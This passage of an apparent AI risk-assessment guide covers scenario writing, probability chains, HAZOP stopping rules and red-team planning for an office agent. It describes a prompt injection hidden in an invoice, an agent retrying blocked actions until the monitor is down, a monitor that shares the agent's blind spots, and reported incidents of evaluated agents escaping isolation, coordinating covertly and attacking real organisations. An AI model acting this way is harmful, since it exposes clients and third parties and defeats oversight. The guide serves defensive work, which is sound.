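The Treasury asks insurers mainly for their losses from the attack, not for its likelihood. The precedent therefore shows that companies can estimate the cost of an event that has never happened, but it is little evidence that they can estimate how often it would happen, which is harder.

### What a scenario needs

Carpenter and colleagues say a scenario should name the actors (people, machines or nature) and describe what each does and in what circumstances. The events should follow one another without a gap. A scenario that is also meant to help with prevention needs at least one point where a different action would have avoided the loss.

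A scenario for the office agent could read as follows:

> On 30 January, the day before tax returns are due, a thief sends the accountancy firm an invoice from a supplier's hacked account. In white text on the last page, the thief has instructed the agent to send a client's tax return to an address that resembles the client's. The agent reads the invoice while matching payments and drafts the message. The monitor allows it. At 6.15 p.m. an accountant with 40 drafts waiting approves it. The thief uses the return to redirect a £100,000 refund.

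The monitor and the accountant could each have prevented this loss. The deadline and the 40 drafts help an estimator judge whether the accountant would read the message carefully. The writer can leave out the colour of the supplier's logo, which would not help. Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much detail is enough. In their model, more detail leaves the average loss estimate unchanged but reduces the error in individual estimates.

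### Why writers and estimators work separately

People who have spent a week making a scenario believable are poorly placed to judge how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues therefore have the likelihood estimated by people who did not write the scenario and can treat it sceptically. This also lets writers explore an extreme possibility without having to defend a probability for it.

For the office agent, the security specialist and the accountant could write the scenario, and a fraud investigator and an insurer could estimate its frequency and cost. The estimators will need some facts from the writers, such as how many invoices the agent reads each week. They can ask for these in writing, which keeps the writers from arguing for their scenario.

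### What an analyst misses without scenarios

Carpenter and colleagues compare the underwriters with an analyst who relies on observed events and only sometimes notices an imagined one. For one type of catastrophe, the difference between the analyst's estimate of the average yearly loss and the underwriters' estimate is:

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

- π (pi) is the probability that the analyst notices the risk anyway, from 0 to 1.
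- λ (lambda) is the underwriters' estimate of how many times a year the catastrophe happens.
- ξ (xi) is their estimate of the average loss each time.

Suppose π is 0.25, λ is 0.02 a year (once in 50 years) and ξ is $10 billion. The underwriters expect an average loss of 0.02 × $10 billion, or $200 million a year. The analyst counts only a quarter of this, $50 million. The formula gives (0.25 − 1) × 0.02 × $10 billion = −$150 million, so the analyst's estimate is $150 million a year too low. With several types of catastrophe, the total difference is the sum of the differences for each type.

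The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year. In the model, the variance shrinks in the same proportion as the average, so with π at 0.25 the standard deviation is half what it should be. An insurer relying on the analyst could reserve too little money for a bad year.

To get these results, Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which would be false if all the underwriters made the same mistake. They assume that nobody forgets an imagined event and that the record contains everything an estimator needs, but a one-line entry in a hazard log may be hard to understand after its author leaves. They also treat catastrophes as independent, although they expect real attacks to cluster when criminals discover a new technique.

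The hardest assumption to test is that the underwriters are right on average. A car insurer finds out every year whether its estimates were good, but no catastrophe has occurred that could test the underwriters' estimates. The formula measures how far the analyst's estimate is from the underwriters', which may be wrong. If the true frequency in the example were once in 500 years, the true average loss would be $20 million a year, and the analyst's $50 million would be much closer to it than the underwriters' $200 million.

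There is no obvious way to measure π either. Since π cannot exceed 1, the formula can never show that the analyst overestimated the risk. It helps explain why ignoring imagined events lowers an estimate, but it can't establish that a particular estimate is too low.

### Overanxious estimators

Carpenter and colleagues call an event a "red line event" if its expected loss would lead a regulator to ban or delay an AI system. They also consider the possibility that overanxious underwriters exaggerate that loss and get a harmless system banned or delayed.

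A false alarm is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance an exaggerated one. Suppose one round on a type of risk produces an estimate of $5 billion a year, while every other round produces $200 million. The average rises to $2.6 billion if this is the second round, but only to $440 million if it is the twentieth. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an analyst who ignored the scenario could avoid the false alarm altogether.

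Separating the roles works better when the writers are anxious and the underwriters are calm, because the underwriters can give a terrifying story a very low frequency. But this holds only if the underwriters' errors about frequency get smaller as the imagined disaster gets larger. Carpenter and colleagues do not test this, and there is reason to doubt it, because people find it hard to tell one low probability from another, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out. For a $1 trillion loss, mistaking an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 for 1 in 1,000,000 changes the expected annual loss from $100 million to $1 million.

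### Estimating a scenario step by step

Wisakanto and colleagues make such judgements easier by dividing a scenario into steps. The assessors estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, then multiply the results. In a simple case of misuse:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The table applies this to the stolen tax return over the one-year pilot. The probabilities are invented.

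| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice with a hidden instruction reaches the agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The agent drafts the message | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| The monitor allows it | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| The employee approves it | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| The thief gets the refund | 0.5 | 0.0015 |

The result is about 1 in 670. With a loss of £100,000, the average cost is £150 a year.

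Red teaming can supply evidence for some steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of testers who get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. An assessor should treat such a result as partial evidence and ask how closely the test resembles the scenario.

An error in one step changes the result in the same proportion. The 0.2 for the monitor may come from tests on ordinary mistakes, but text that has already deceived the agent may also deceive a similar model. If the true figure is 0.9, the probability of the theft is 4.5 times higher, at 0.00675. If employees also approve messages out of habit, so that 0.3 should be 0.9, the probability of the theft rises to about 0.02, or 1 in 50, and the average cost is about £2,000 a year. Small errors in the same direction also build up. If the estimates for all five steps are half their true values, the final probability is 32 times too low.

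The assessors also have to account for the number of attempts. The table's estimate is for one malicious invoice. If the thief sends 20, and each has the same independent chance of success, the yearly probability rises from 0.0015 to about 0.03. The chain also covers only one route. An instruction to forward the return to a colleague needs a separate estimate, because messages inside the firm skip the approval step.

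### Severity and likelihood bands

Exact probabilities can suggest more knowledge than the assessors have. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore place each outcome in one of six bands for severity and one of nine for likelihood. The severity bands have equivalents for money, jobs, the environment and other kinds of harm, but deaths show the scale most simply:

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Example of comparable harm |
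|---|---|---|
| 1: marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A $20 million theft |
| 2: tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3: severe | 700 | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4: devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| 5: extreme | 3.5 million | A pandemic worse than Covid-19 |
| 6: globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war |

Most of the likelihood bands cover a factor of ten. Level 8 runs from certainty to 1 in 10, level 7 from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and so on down to level 1, which ends at 1 in 100 million. Level 0 is for outcomes less likely than 1 in a trillion, so the published scale has no band for probabilities between those two, such as 1 in a billion. The gap matters for extreme harms, which get a risk level of 4 at likelihood level 1 but 0 at likelihood level 0.

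A standard table converts each pair of severity and likelihood bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Severity counts heavily, so a marginal harm never gets more than 4, while a globally catastrophic one gets 6 even at likelihood level 1.

Each likelihood level covers a range of probabilities, so some errors don't change the level. The theft stays at likelihood level 6 after the assessors correct the figure for the monitor, and moves to level 7 only when they correct the approval step too. But the severity scale is too coarse for the accountancy firm, because the lowest band starts at $10 million. The firm should write its own scale, perhaps starting at £1,000.

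The developer can use the published scale for a scenario in which the same attack works at 1,000 firms at once. The loss would be £100 million, which falls in severity level 1. The developer can't estimate the probability of this scenario by treating the firms as independent, because one successful technique could work against all of them.

### When assessors disagree

Wisakanto and colleagues use a procedure based on the Delphi technique. Each assessor first makes an independent estimate. If the estimates differ widely, the team compares the assumptions behind them. Assessors do not have to agree, and the team keeps the highest estimate that still seems well justified.

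Suppose four assessors put the chance that the monitor allows the message at 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. The fourth explains that the monitor and the agent learned from similar data. If the others can't rebut this, the team keeps 0.9 and asks for a test. Averaging the estimates to 0.35 would have hidden the reason for the disagreement.

Keeping the highest estimate makes sense when the team is deciding what to investigate, since overlooking a serious risk may do more harm than running an unnecessary test. But it is a poor way to estimate an average loss, because if several assessors are right on average, the highest of their estimates will usually be too high. This breaks Carpenter and colleagues' assumption that errors cancel out. Choosing the highest figure at every step of a chain would multiply the exaggeration. A team that needs to compare costs should also record the middle estimate.

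### Vivid detail

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how probable it was that a flood would drown more than 1,000 people. Respondents thought an earthquake in California causing such a flood was more probable than such a flood happening anywhere in North America for any reason. Critics can argue that scenario writers induce this mistake on purpose.

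Carpenter and colleagues accept that writers may favour dramatic events, or events that resemble ones they already know. They argue that even biased scenarios improve an assessment if they add possibilities nobody had considered, and they rely on separate underwriters to keep the probabilities low. This answers only part of the objection, because reading a story may raise the underwriters' estimates even if they have no attachment to it.

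It is better to estimate the frequency from a plain description and the loss from the detailed scenario. Before reading the scenario, the estimators could say how many times a year they expect an outsider to obtain any client's file through the agent. They could then read the full story and estimate the loss. If someone gives the tax theft a higher probability than the whole class of events it belongs to, the facilitator can point out the contradiction.

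Estimating step by step also shows the effect of detail, but it can lead to the opposite mistake, an estimate that is too low. Ten probabilities of 0.7 multiply to less than 0.03, and people may be reluctant to call a step almost certain. A writer could make any danger look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Comparing the product with the direct estimate for the whole class helps catch both mistakes.

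### Tests of expert elicitation

Researchers have begun to assess AI risk through expert elicitation, a set procedure for collecting experts' judgements, because benchmark scores do not measure how much damage a model would enable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a modified Delphi process called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts estimate how different levels of AI capability would change the parts of a risk scenario. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Thinking about both extremes before making a best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence.

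*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports a small trial in which nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would increase each factor in one model of a cyberattack. They then discussed their disagreements with a facilitator and estimated again. The experts differed greatly in how confident they were. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities. The disagreement grew when they considered AI systems that could do harder benchmark tasks.

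The closer agreement on probabilities can hide large differences in expected loss. Probabilities have to lie between 0 and 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit, so probability estimates can look close even when one is many times the other. If one expert says 0.001 and another says 0.01, their expected losses differ by a factor of ten if their other estimates match. The trial suggests that a team assessing the office agent should spend more of its discussion on how many attacks to expect and how large the loss from each would be.

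The researchers also had language models play the part of experts. The models' probabilities were close to the human ones, but the models often predicted smaller increases in quantities. Their estimates of total risk were also lower, and the gap widened for more capable AI. The human estimates were more uncertain. Since nobody knows the true values, the trial can't show which group was more accurate.

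*Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias. A team could still use simulated experts to find steps that deserve more discussion, as long as the human experts record their own estimates first. Agreement among several copies of one model should count as a single opinion, because the copies are likely to share the same errors.

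## Time limits and rules for closing a line of speculation

A hazard identification exercise has no natural end, because a team could always add another step to a scenario or another cause to a deviation. The organiser therefore needs the team to agree on stopping rules, or criteria for closing part of the work, before the exercise begins. If the team chooses them on the last afternoon, tiredness and the release date will influence the choice.

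The facilitator decides when to close a line of speculation (a chain of "what if" reasoning from a cause to a possible harm) and when to end the day's session. The organiser decides when to end the whole exercise. These decisions need different reasons. Fatigue is a good reason to end the day's session but not to close a line of speculation, because it has no bearing on whether the hazard is real.

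### When nobody can name a credible cause

In BSI's flow chart for HAZOP, the team asks whether a deviation is credible before investigating its causes and consequences. If not, the team moves to the next guide word.

With an AI system, the team may be unable to name a cause only because nobody understands the model well enough. Wisakanto and colleagues note that engineers can calculate how often a power grid will fail from the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but they can't divide a neural network into parts in this way. For example, the engineer may see no reason why the office agent would delete its own action log, but if the firm keeps the log on the shared drive, an agent told to free up space might delete it along with other large files.

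Anyone who wants to close a line of speculation because it lacks a cause should name what prevents the deviation, such as a permission that the agent doesn't have. If nobody can name anything, the team should assume that the deviation happens and discuss the consequences. Pointing to a safeguard is not enough, because BSI wants teams to explore and list a hazard even when a safeguard against it exists.

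### When two failures have to coincide

Many HAZOP teams close a line of speculation if the harm requires two unrelated failures at once. Engineers call this the double jeopardy rule. Safety Solutions, a New Zealand consultancy, gives the example of a tube bursting in a heat exchanger just as the plant loses the compressed air for its instruments. If each failure happens on one day in 1,000 and they are independent, both happen on one day in a million.

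According to Process Improvement Institute, another consultancy, engineers invented the rule to avoid wasting time on such combinations. A plant with enough safeguards against each failure separately very likely has enough for the rare occasions when both occur.

The double jeopardy rule is easy to misapply. Process Improvement Institute notes that the two failures don't have to begin together, because one can happen long before the other and remain undiscovered. A deviation followed by the failure of a safeguard is not double jeopardy either, and a team that excludes such cases will miss many ordinary accidents. H2Tools, a website on hydrogen safety, describes a facility whose team had for years left out scenarios with multiple failures. None of the many auditors and government inspectors had challenged this. When a new coordinator objected, the team leader seemed to regard the objection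 as a minor technical disagreement.

The failures may also share a cause. Process Improvement Institute gives the example of tired workers during a plant restart. If fatigue makes each of two errors 20 times more likely, the chance of both rises by a factor of 400.

Hidden text could cause both the office agent and its monitor to fail. Suppose the agent obeys 1 in 100 hidden instructions, and the monitor misses 1 in 100 dangerous actions. If these failures were independent, 1 in 10,000 hidden instructions would succeed, but if every text that deceives the agent also deceives the monitor, 1 in 100 would. Shared failures are most likely when the developer uses the same model for both jobs.

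An agent may also find the gap between two safeguards by searching for it. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system can discover and exploit failure modes that nobody knew about, which makes standard reliability calculations insufficient. Suppose the monitor's server is down for one 15-minute period each day, and actions go through unchecked during that time. A single dangerous action at a random moment has about a 1% chance of escaping the monitor. An agent that retries a blocked action every ten minutes is certain to get it through within a day, even if it has no plan to evade the monitor. An outside attacker can use the same method.

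*Hazard identification* (2022), from the Australian offshore regulator NOPSEMA, is more cautious than the double jeopardy rule. It advises operators to recognise that failures can combine even when this seems highly unlikely. Process Improvement Institute discusses double failures that seem credible, reasoning that if team members can think of one, it has probably happened before. That test is less useful for a new AI system, which has little history.

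A team studying an AI system should close a line of speculation as double jeopardy only if it can explain why the failures are unrelated. It should keep the line open if both failures involve the same model, training data, account or supplier, or if one person or agent could cause both or wait for them to coincide. The team doesn't have to work through every combination in the meeting. BSI suggests examining multiple deviations afterwards with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would produce a chosen event.

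### Minor consequences, missing facts and proposed solutions

The NSW Department of Planning allows a team to drop a deviation whose consequences are trivial. Without such a threshold, the accountancy firm could spend an hour on misspelt greetings. But an AI system can repeat a small error many times before anyone notices. An error of £5 per invoice costs a firm that sends 500 invoices a month £2,500 a month, or £2.5 million across 1,000 firms using the same agent. The team should therefore compare the threshold with the total loss over the period on the scope sheet, and the developer should count the losses of all its customers. The team also has to follow a line to its end before dropping it as trivial, because a strange sentence in the agent's notes is harmless only until the agent obeys it.

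When a line of speculation depends on a fact that nobody present knows, the facilitator should close it and record the question, because more discussion won't supply the fact. If the question is about an AI model, answering it often requires a test, and the answer may change with the next version.

Teams also drift from finding problems to solving them. The NSW Department of Planning advises them to carry on with the study and leave unsolved problems for later. BSI agrees that solutions are not a primary aim, but wants the recorder to write down any that people suggest. A solution can create another hazard, which a team that moves on quickly may miss. For example, requiring approval for internal messages would stop the office agent from forwarding a tax file to the wrong colleague, but it would also add to the requests that employees may already be approving without reading. BSI advises the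 project manager to consider reconvening the team before anyone makes significant changes.

### The list of deferred items

The facilitator can also set a time limit for each line of speculation, perhaps ten minutes without a new cause or consequence. Reaching the limit is a reason to defer the line, but it doesn't show that the hazard is unimportant.

Deferring an item is safe only if someone returns to it. BSI requires a named person to be responsible for answering each question. The study leader usually has no authority to make people act on the results, so BSI also asks the organisation to make someone with enough authority responsible for follow-up before the study starts. For the office agent, this could be the manager who approves the release.

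The list should also state what the team will assume until it has an answer. A pessimistic assumption gives people a reason to find out:

| Deferred question | Who answers it | How to find out | Assumption until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the monitor check the agent's notes? | Monitor's engineer | Put a forbidden instruction in the notes during a test | It does not |
| What does the agent do when the monitor is down? | Safety specialist | Switch the monitor off in a test | It acts unchecked |
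| Can the firm restore a damaged ledger? | IT administrator | Restore one from the nightly backup | It cannot |
| Would approving internal messages overload employees? | Accountant | Count the requests during a one-week trial | It would |

Each person brings the answer to the facilitator, who reopens the line with at least the system engineer and the outsider. If no answer arrives by the deadline, the manager has to decide whether the release is acceptable under the pessimistic assumption, and the scribe records the reason.

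### How long a session should last

BSI says that sessions should be limited in length because a HAZOP depends on the team's alertness, but it leaves the number of hours to the study leader. Consultants are more specific. Kadam's *How long should a HAZOP session last?* reports that many organisations limit intensive work to half a day, or to about six effective hours with regular breaks. The Petro Solutions' *How to Prepare for an Effective HAZOP Workshop* sets a maximum of seven hours a day in person and six online.

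*Applications of HAZOP and What-If Safety Reviews*, a textbook for the oil and chemical industries, warns that after about a week of meetings people become bored and want to return to their normal work. *Human factors in the HAZOP process* recommends frequent breaks, spreading meetings over several days, and sending out information in advance.

All this advice comes from experience, and none of these sources measured how many hazards a team finds in its sixth hour compared with its first. A team can collect some of its own evidence by having the scribe record the time of each entry. Fewer entries in the afternoon could mean that people are tired or that the functions reviewed then are safer, so the facilitator should vary the order of the functions. The most important ones, such as monitoring and suspension, should still come early in a session.

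Safety Solutions' *How to Run an Efficient Procedural HAZOP Without Missing Real Risks* estimates that a team studying a continuous process covers perhaps 50 to 75 combinations of plant section and guide word a day, or about five to seven minutes each in a six-hour day. At that pace, the office agent's 80 combinations would take between six and a half and nine and a half hours, rather than four hours at three minutes each. Safety Solutions advises teams to cut combinations that add no insight, because working through them leads to fatigue and boredom. For an AI system, the outsider should agree to each cut, since the engineer may mistake an unfamiliar combination for an empty one.

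Teams new to the method need extra time. According to the textbook, they can be expected to spend the first day or so learning it, and The Petro Solutions advises planners to assume that a new team won't finish even one section of the plant on the first day.

The meeting is only part of the work. DOE's *Table 4.17 Time Estimates for Using the HAZOP Study Method* (2004), from a handbook of the U.S. Department of Energy, has these estimates:

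| System | Preparation | Meetings | Writing up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or simple | 8 to 12 hours | 1 to 3 days | 2 to 6 days |
| Large or complex | 2 to 4 days | 1 to 4 weeks | 2 to 6 weeks |

The leader and the scribe do most of the preparation and write-up. For the office agent, the organiser could plan three or four half-day meetings within two weeks and set aside several more days for the scribe.

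### When to end the whole exercise

A team usually finds fewer new hazards as it goes on. Suppose four sessions on the office agent produce 24, 12, 5 and 3 new hazards. The fall could mean that few hazards remain, or that the same seven people have run out of ideas. Carpenter and colleagues note that repeated work on one category of risk may become more efficient but lose the benefit of different approaches. Before stopping, the organiser should try a session with another technique or several new people. If the number rises again, the earlier fall came from the method or the team.

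Carpenter and colleagues also show mathematically that writing scenarios gains most in the early rounds. The comparison is again with the analyst who relies on observed events, but this time the analyst gradually notices more of the imagined risks. The analyst notices a share π₁ in the first round and approaches a maximum, π_max, at a speed set by ψ (psi). In round *r*, the share is:

π(*r*) = π_max − (π_max − π₁) × e^(−ψ(*r* − 1))

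(The published formula subtracts π₁ where this one subtracts π_max − π₁, so its analyst doesn't start at π₁. The gain falls over the rounds in both versions.) If the underwriters expect a loss of $200 million a year, and π₁ is 0.25, π_max is 0.75 and ψ is 0.5, the results are:

| Round | Share the analyst notices | Yearly loss the analyst misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | $150 million |
| 2 | 45% | $111 million |
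| 5 | 68% | $64 million |
| 10 | 74% | $51 million |

The gain falls because Carpenter and colleagues assume, but didn't measure, that the analyst improves. The result doesn't mean that scenario writers run out of new hazards. In the example, the analyst would keep missing at least $50 million a year no matter how many rounds passed.

Under one stopping rule, another round is worthwhile if the effort of writing and estimating a scenario is justified by the value of better estimates, new ways to prevent harm, and keeping options open. Later rounds will probably add less if one scenario teaches people about a whole class of events, but it may never be right to stop if new kinds of catastrophe keep appearing.

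This rule is hard to apply because the team has to estimate the cost of hazards it hasn't thought of. Suppose another session on the office agent would cost £4,000 and find two new hazards. If each would cost the firm £1,500, the session isn't worth holding. But if each has a 1% chance of leading to a £1 million loss, the total expected loss is £20,000, and preventing a quarter of that would more than cover the cost of the session.

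The team should always record why it stopped. If a method samples possible hazards, as that of Wisakanto and colleagues does, stopping assumes that the sample was large enough. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to document their assumptions, and the log should therefore also show how many new hazards each session found and why the organiser thought more work would add little.

### The Good–Turing estimate

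A team can also estimate how likely its next finding is to be new. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

Chance that the next finding is a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of findings

Suppose red teamers record 40 failures of the office agent, including repeats, and sort them into kinds. If six kinds occurred only once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 6/40, or 15%.

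The reasoning assumes that any of the 40 findings could equally well have come last. The last finding would have been of a new kind only if no other finding was of the same kind, which is true of six of the 40.

The estimate assumes that each finding is an independent draw from the same set of possibilities, with the same chances each time. If testers copy each other's successes, repeats become more common and the estimate is too low. Deliberately avoiding known failures makes repeats rarer and the estimate too high. A new model, tool or group of testers changes the chances, so the team has to start a new count.

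The team also has to define the kinds of finding before counting them. If it treats hidden instructions in e-mails, attachments and web pages as three kinds, it will have more kinds seen once than if it treats them as one. The estimate is also rough with only 40 findings. If two more findings each repeated a different kind previously seen once, the estimate would fall from 15% to 4/42, or about 10%.

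A session's hazard log is unsuitable for this calculation because people rarely raise a hazard that is already on the screen. Almost every entry would appear once, and the estimate would be close to 100%. The facilitator can instead count the hazards on the lists that people write silently before the discussion. This is still an approximation, because each person lists a hazard at most once.

A result of 15% doesn't mean that the team has missed 15% of the hazards, because hundreds of rare hazards could make up that 15%. One of them could be worse than everything found so far. Capture–recapture methods, which compare the findings of separate teams, estimate the number of missing hazards more directly. The Good–Turing estimate also leaves out anything the search could never find, such as behaviour that a model shows only when nobody is testing it. For risks that nobody can foresee, Wisakanto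 and colleagues recommend including an ample buffer in the assessed risk.

### Stopping rules for the office agent

The limits below are starting points for a small pilot, and no experiment supports the exact numbers. The rules for reopening the exercise draw on NOPSEMA, which wants operators to repeat hazard identification at set intervals and also after a modification, a dangerous occurrence or the discovery of a deficient safeguard.

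| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Leave a line: no credible cause | Close it if someone names what prevents the deviation. Otherwise, assume that it happens. |
| Leave a line: two failures needed | Close it only if the engineer and the outsider agree that the failures share no cause and that nobody, including the agent, could bring about both or wait for them. |
| Leave a line: minor consequence | Close it if the total loss would be under £1,000 over the year and no confidential data or outsiders are involved. The developer applies its own limit to all customers together. |
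| Leave a line: missing fact | Defer it at once, with a name, a deadline and a pessimistic assumption. |
| Leave a line: talk of solutions | After two minutes, record the proposal and return to the hazard. Examine the proposal before anyone adopts it. |
| Leave a line: time limit | Defer it after ten minutes without a new cause or consequence. |
| End a session | Stop after three and a half hours, with a break every hour. Mark the place and resume there next time. Never rush the remaining guide words. |
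| End the exercise | Stop when the team has covered or explicitly excluded every combination, the manager has dealt with every deferred item, and a final session with a new technique or new people has found no serious new hazard. |
| Check with Good–Turing | Continue if more than 5% of at least 40 separate findings are of kinds seen once. A lower figure is not enough to justify stopping. |
| If time runs out | Record the exercise as incomplete and list what remains. The manager decides whether to delay the pilot or remove the tools and permissions that the team has not examined. |
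| Reopen the exercise | Meet again after any change to the model, tools or permissions, after an incident or the failure of a safeguard, and every three months during the pilot. |

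## Planning and running a red-team exercise

Some entries in a hazard log depend on claims that discussion cannot settle, such as whether the monitor would stop a forwarded tax file. A red-team exercise can test these claims. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes four steps: choose the testers and the threats they should consider, choose the versions of the system they will use, prepare the interface and instructions, and turn the results into evaluations. An exercise on an agent needs more preparation because the agent can affect people and computers outside the test.

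The worked example is entry 3 in the office agent's log. An outsider hides an instruction in an invoice, and the agent forwards a client's tax file to an employee who has no right to see it. All of the agent's test results are invented.

### Turning a log entry into a test question

Ahmad and colleagues want testers to begin with a hypothesis about what the risk is, whom it affects, and who or what poses it. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe Microsoft's practice. They recommend starting from a possible harm and working back to the ways someone could cause it, because a team that starts from attack methods is less likely to find problems that matter in practice. For entry 3, the red team could write:

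> Can an outsider who can only e-mail the firm cause office agent 1.0 to send a client's tax file to an employee who has no right to see it?

The question specifies the system, the attacker, the attacker's access and the harm, so two testers would agree on whether a run had failed. If the question were only whether the agent obeys hidden instructions, one tester might count obeying a harmless instruction as a failure and another might not.

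A person can cause harm without meaning to. For example, a client might write "please pass this on to payroll", and the agent might attach the wrong file. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker does so deliberately. The team should therefore include some innocent e-mails in the test.

Some entries don't need a red team. For example, the firm can check the staff rota to see whether anyone is on duty at night. Testers can also skip attacks that rely on an ability the model lacks.

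### Choosing the version, access and safeguards

Ahmad and colleagues compare four levels of access:

| Access | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | Early signs of what the model can do, in time to influence its further training | The model is harder to use and may not show its full ability |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses as intended | The finished product will behave differently |
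| Unreleased model with model and system safeguards | Whether filters and other outside controls work | The live service may have further controls, such as action against abusive accounts |
| Released product | How the complete system behaves | The public is already using it |

Testers also need to know how much of the system's design they may see. In black-box testing they know no more than an outside attacker would, while in white-box testing they can study the design. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) notes that a company using another firm's commercial model can usually do only black-box tests on it. The office agent's developer owns the agent and the monitor, so it can run both kinds of test. The outside testers should start without design information and then repeat their attacks with it, since an attacker may eventually obtain that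 information.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a test of safeguards include a version without them, so that testers can compare the two. If the office agent never obeys the instruction in the invoice, a run without a leak is no evidence that the monitor works. The team therefore runs every test once with the monitor off and once with it on.

Microsoft followed a similar order with GPT-4. According to *What is red teaming?*, a paper by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft's specialists first explored the model without the company's own safeguards and later tested Bing Chat, the product built on it, with safeguards in place. In the second round, they started from an established list of risks and still found new ones.

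The last choice is where to run the test. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that testing a live system can disrupt the service, and that attacks can permanently degrade a system that learns from its users. A test copy avoids these risks but may behave differently from the live system. For the office agent, the developer builds a copy of the firm with invented clients, then lists every setting that differs from the real firm's.

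### Rules of engagement

Before testing starts, the red team and the host organisation agree in writing on what the testers may do. Computer security firms call this document the rules of engagement. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, say it should cover the scope, the attackers to imitate, legal protection, and the timetable for disclosing and fixing faults. The host's duties include protecting testers who act in good faith and letting them publish after a grace period.

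Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams have neglected this stage. They cite a review in which none of 99 papers on AI red teaming reported a pre-engagement stage, which is when the two sides would settle such rules. The office agent's rules could be short:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted targets | The test copy of the agent, the monitor, the mailboxes and the shared drive |
| Forbidden targets | Real clients and employees, the e-mail provider, the public package library, and anything else outside the test network |
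| Attacker to imitate | An outsider who can send e-mail and has no password |
| Period | Two weeks, in working hours, with someone watching every run |
| Reasons to stop | A connection outside the test network, real personal data in the test, or a failure of the monitoring |
| Authority | Anyone involved can stop the test. Only the manager who approves the release can restart it. |
| Urgent findings | The tester phones the system engineer the same day. |
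| Legal protection | The developer and the firm take no action against testers who keep to the rules. |
| Publication | Testers may publish 90 days after reporting a fault, but without the text of a working attack. |

If the testers come from another company, the Japan AI Safety Institute advises a contract that covers confidentiality and security, forbids subcontracting and allows audits where necessary. The contract can also specify who is liable if something goes wrong. Ahmad and colleagues note that early access can give outside testers an unfair advantage in research or business, so the contract should define how they may use what they learn.

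### When a test harms outsiders

An agent under test may break the rules of engagement that bind its testers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

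METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

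Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The package was on PyPI, a public library of Python software.

The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned internet actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). If the office agent took such actions in the same share of runs, and the runs were independent, there would be an 82% chance of at least one such action in a series of 20 runs. The rate could be very different for another model or task, but the team should plan for an attempt to leave the test environment.

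The office agent can run code and reach a public package library, so its team needs to make four checks before the first run:

| Check | Arrangement | Proof before testing starts |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | A separate network blocks every outside connection. The agent uses fake mailboxes and a private copy of the package library. | From inside, an engineer tries and fails to reach a public website, an outside mailbox and the files of another run. |
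| Live monitoring | One person watches the agent's actions and its network traffic. | A planted connection attempt reaches that person within a minute. |
| Halt procedure | The halt cuts off the network first, then stops the agent and every program it has started. It preserves the logs. | The team rehearses a halt and finds nothing still running. |
| Notice to third parties | One person is responsible for warning the e-mail provider, the cloud host and anyone else the test could affect. | Each contact has confirmed the phone number and knows the test dates. |

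The engineer should repeat the isolation check after every change to the test environment, because a change may make a previously safe setting unsafe. The team should also check that separate runs can't exchange files, since blocking internet access doesn't isolate agents from each other.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide, which predates these incidents, covers much of this. It tells red teams to notify organisations whose systems the test may affect, and to agree on stopping criteria and a chain of contacts. It also warns that a real attack could happen during the exercise, and that people might respond wrongly or too late.

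The guide suggests that a red team ask for some alerts to be suppressed during the test, because its attacks will set off so many. This is risky with an agent, since it could suppress the alert about a real escape. The team should instead keep the alerts on and send them to the person watching the test.

Notice to third parties is meant to help them quickly recognise where the agent's activity is coming from and reach someone who can stop it. It doesn't give the agent permission to attack them. If the agent reaches an organisation that nobody warned, the developer should contact that organisation immediately, without waiting to find out exactly what happened.

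### Setting the effort for elicitation

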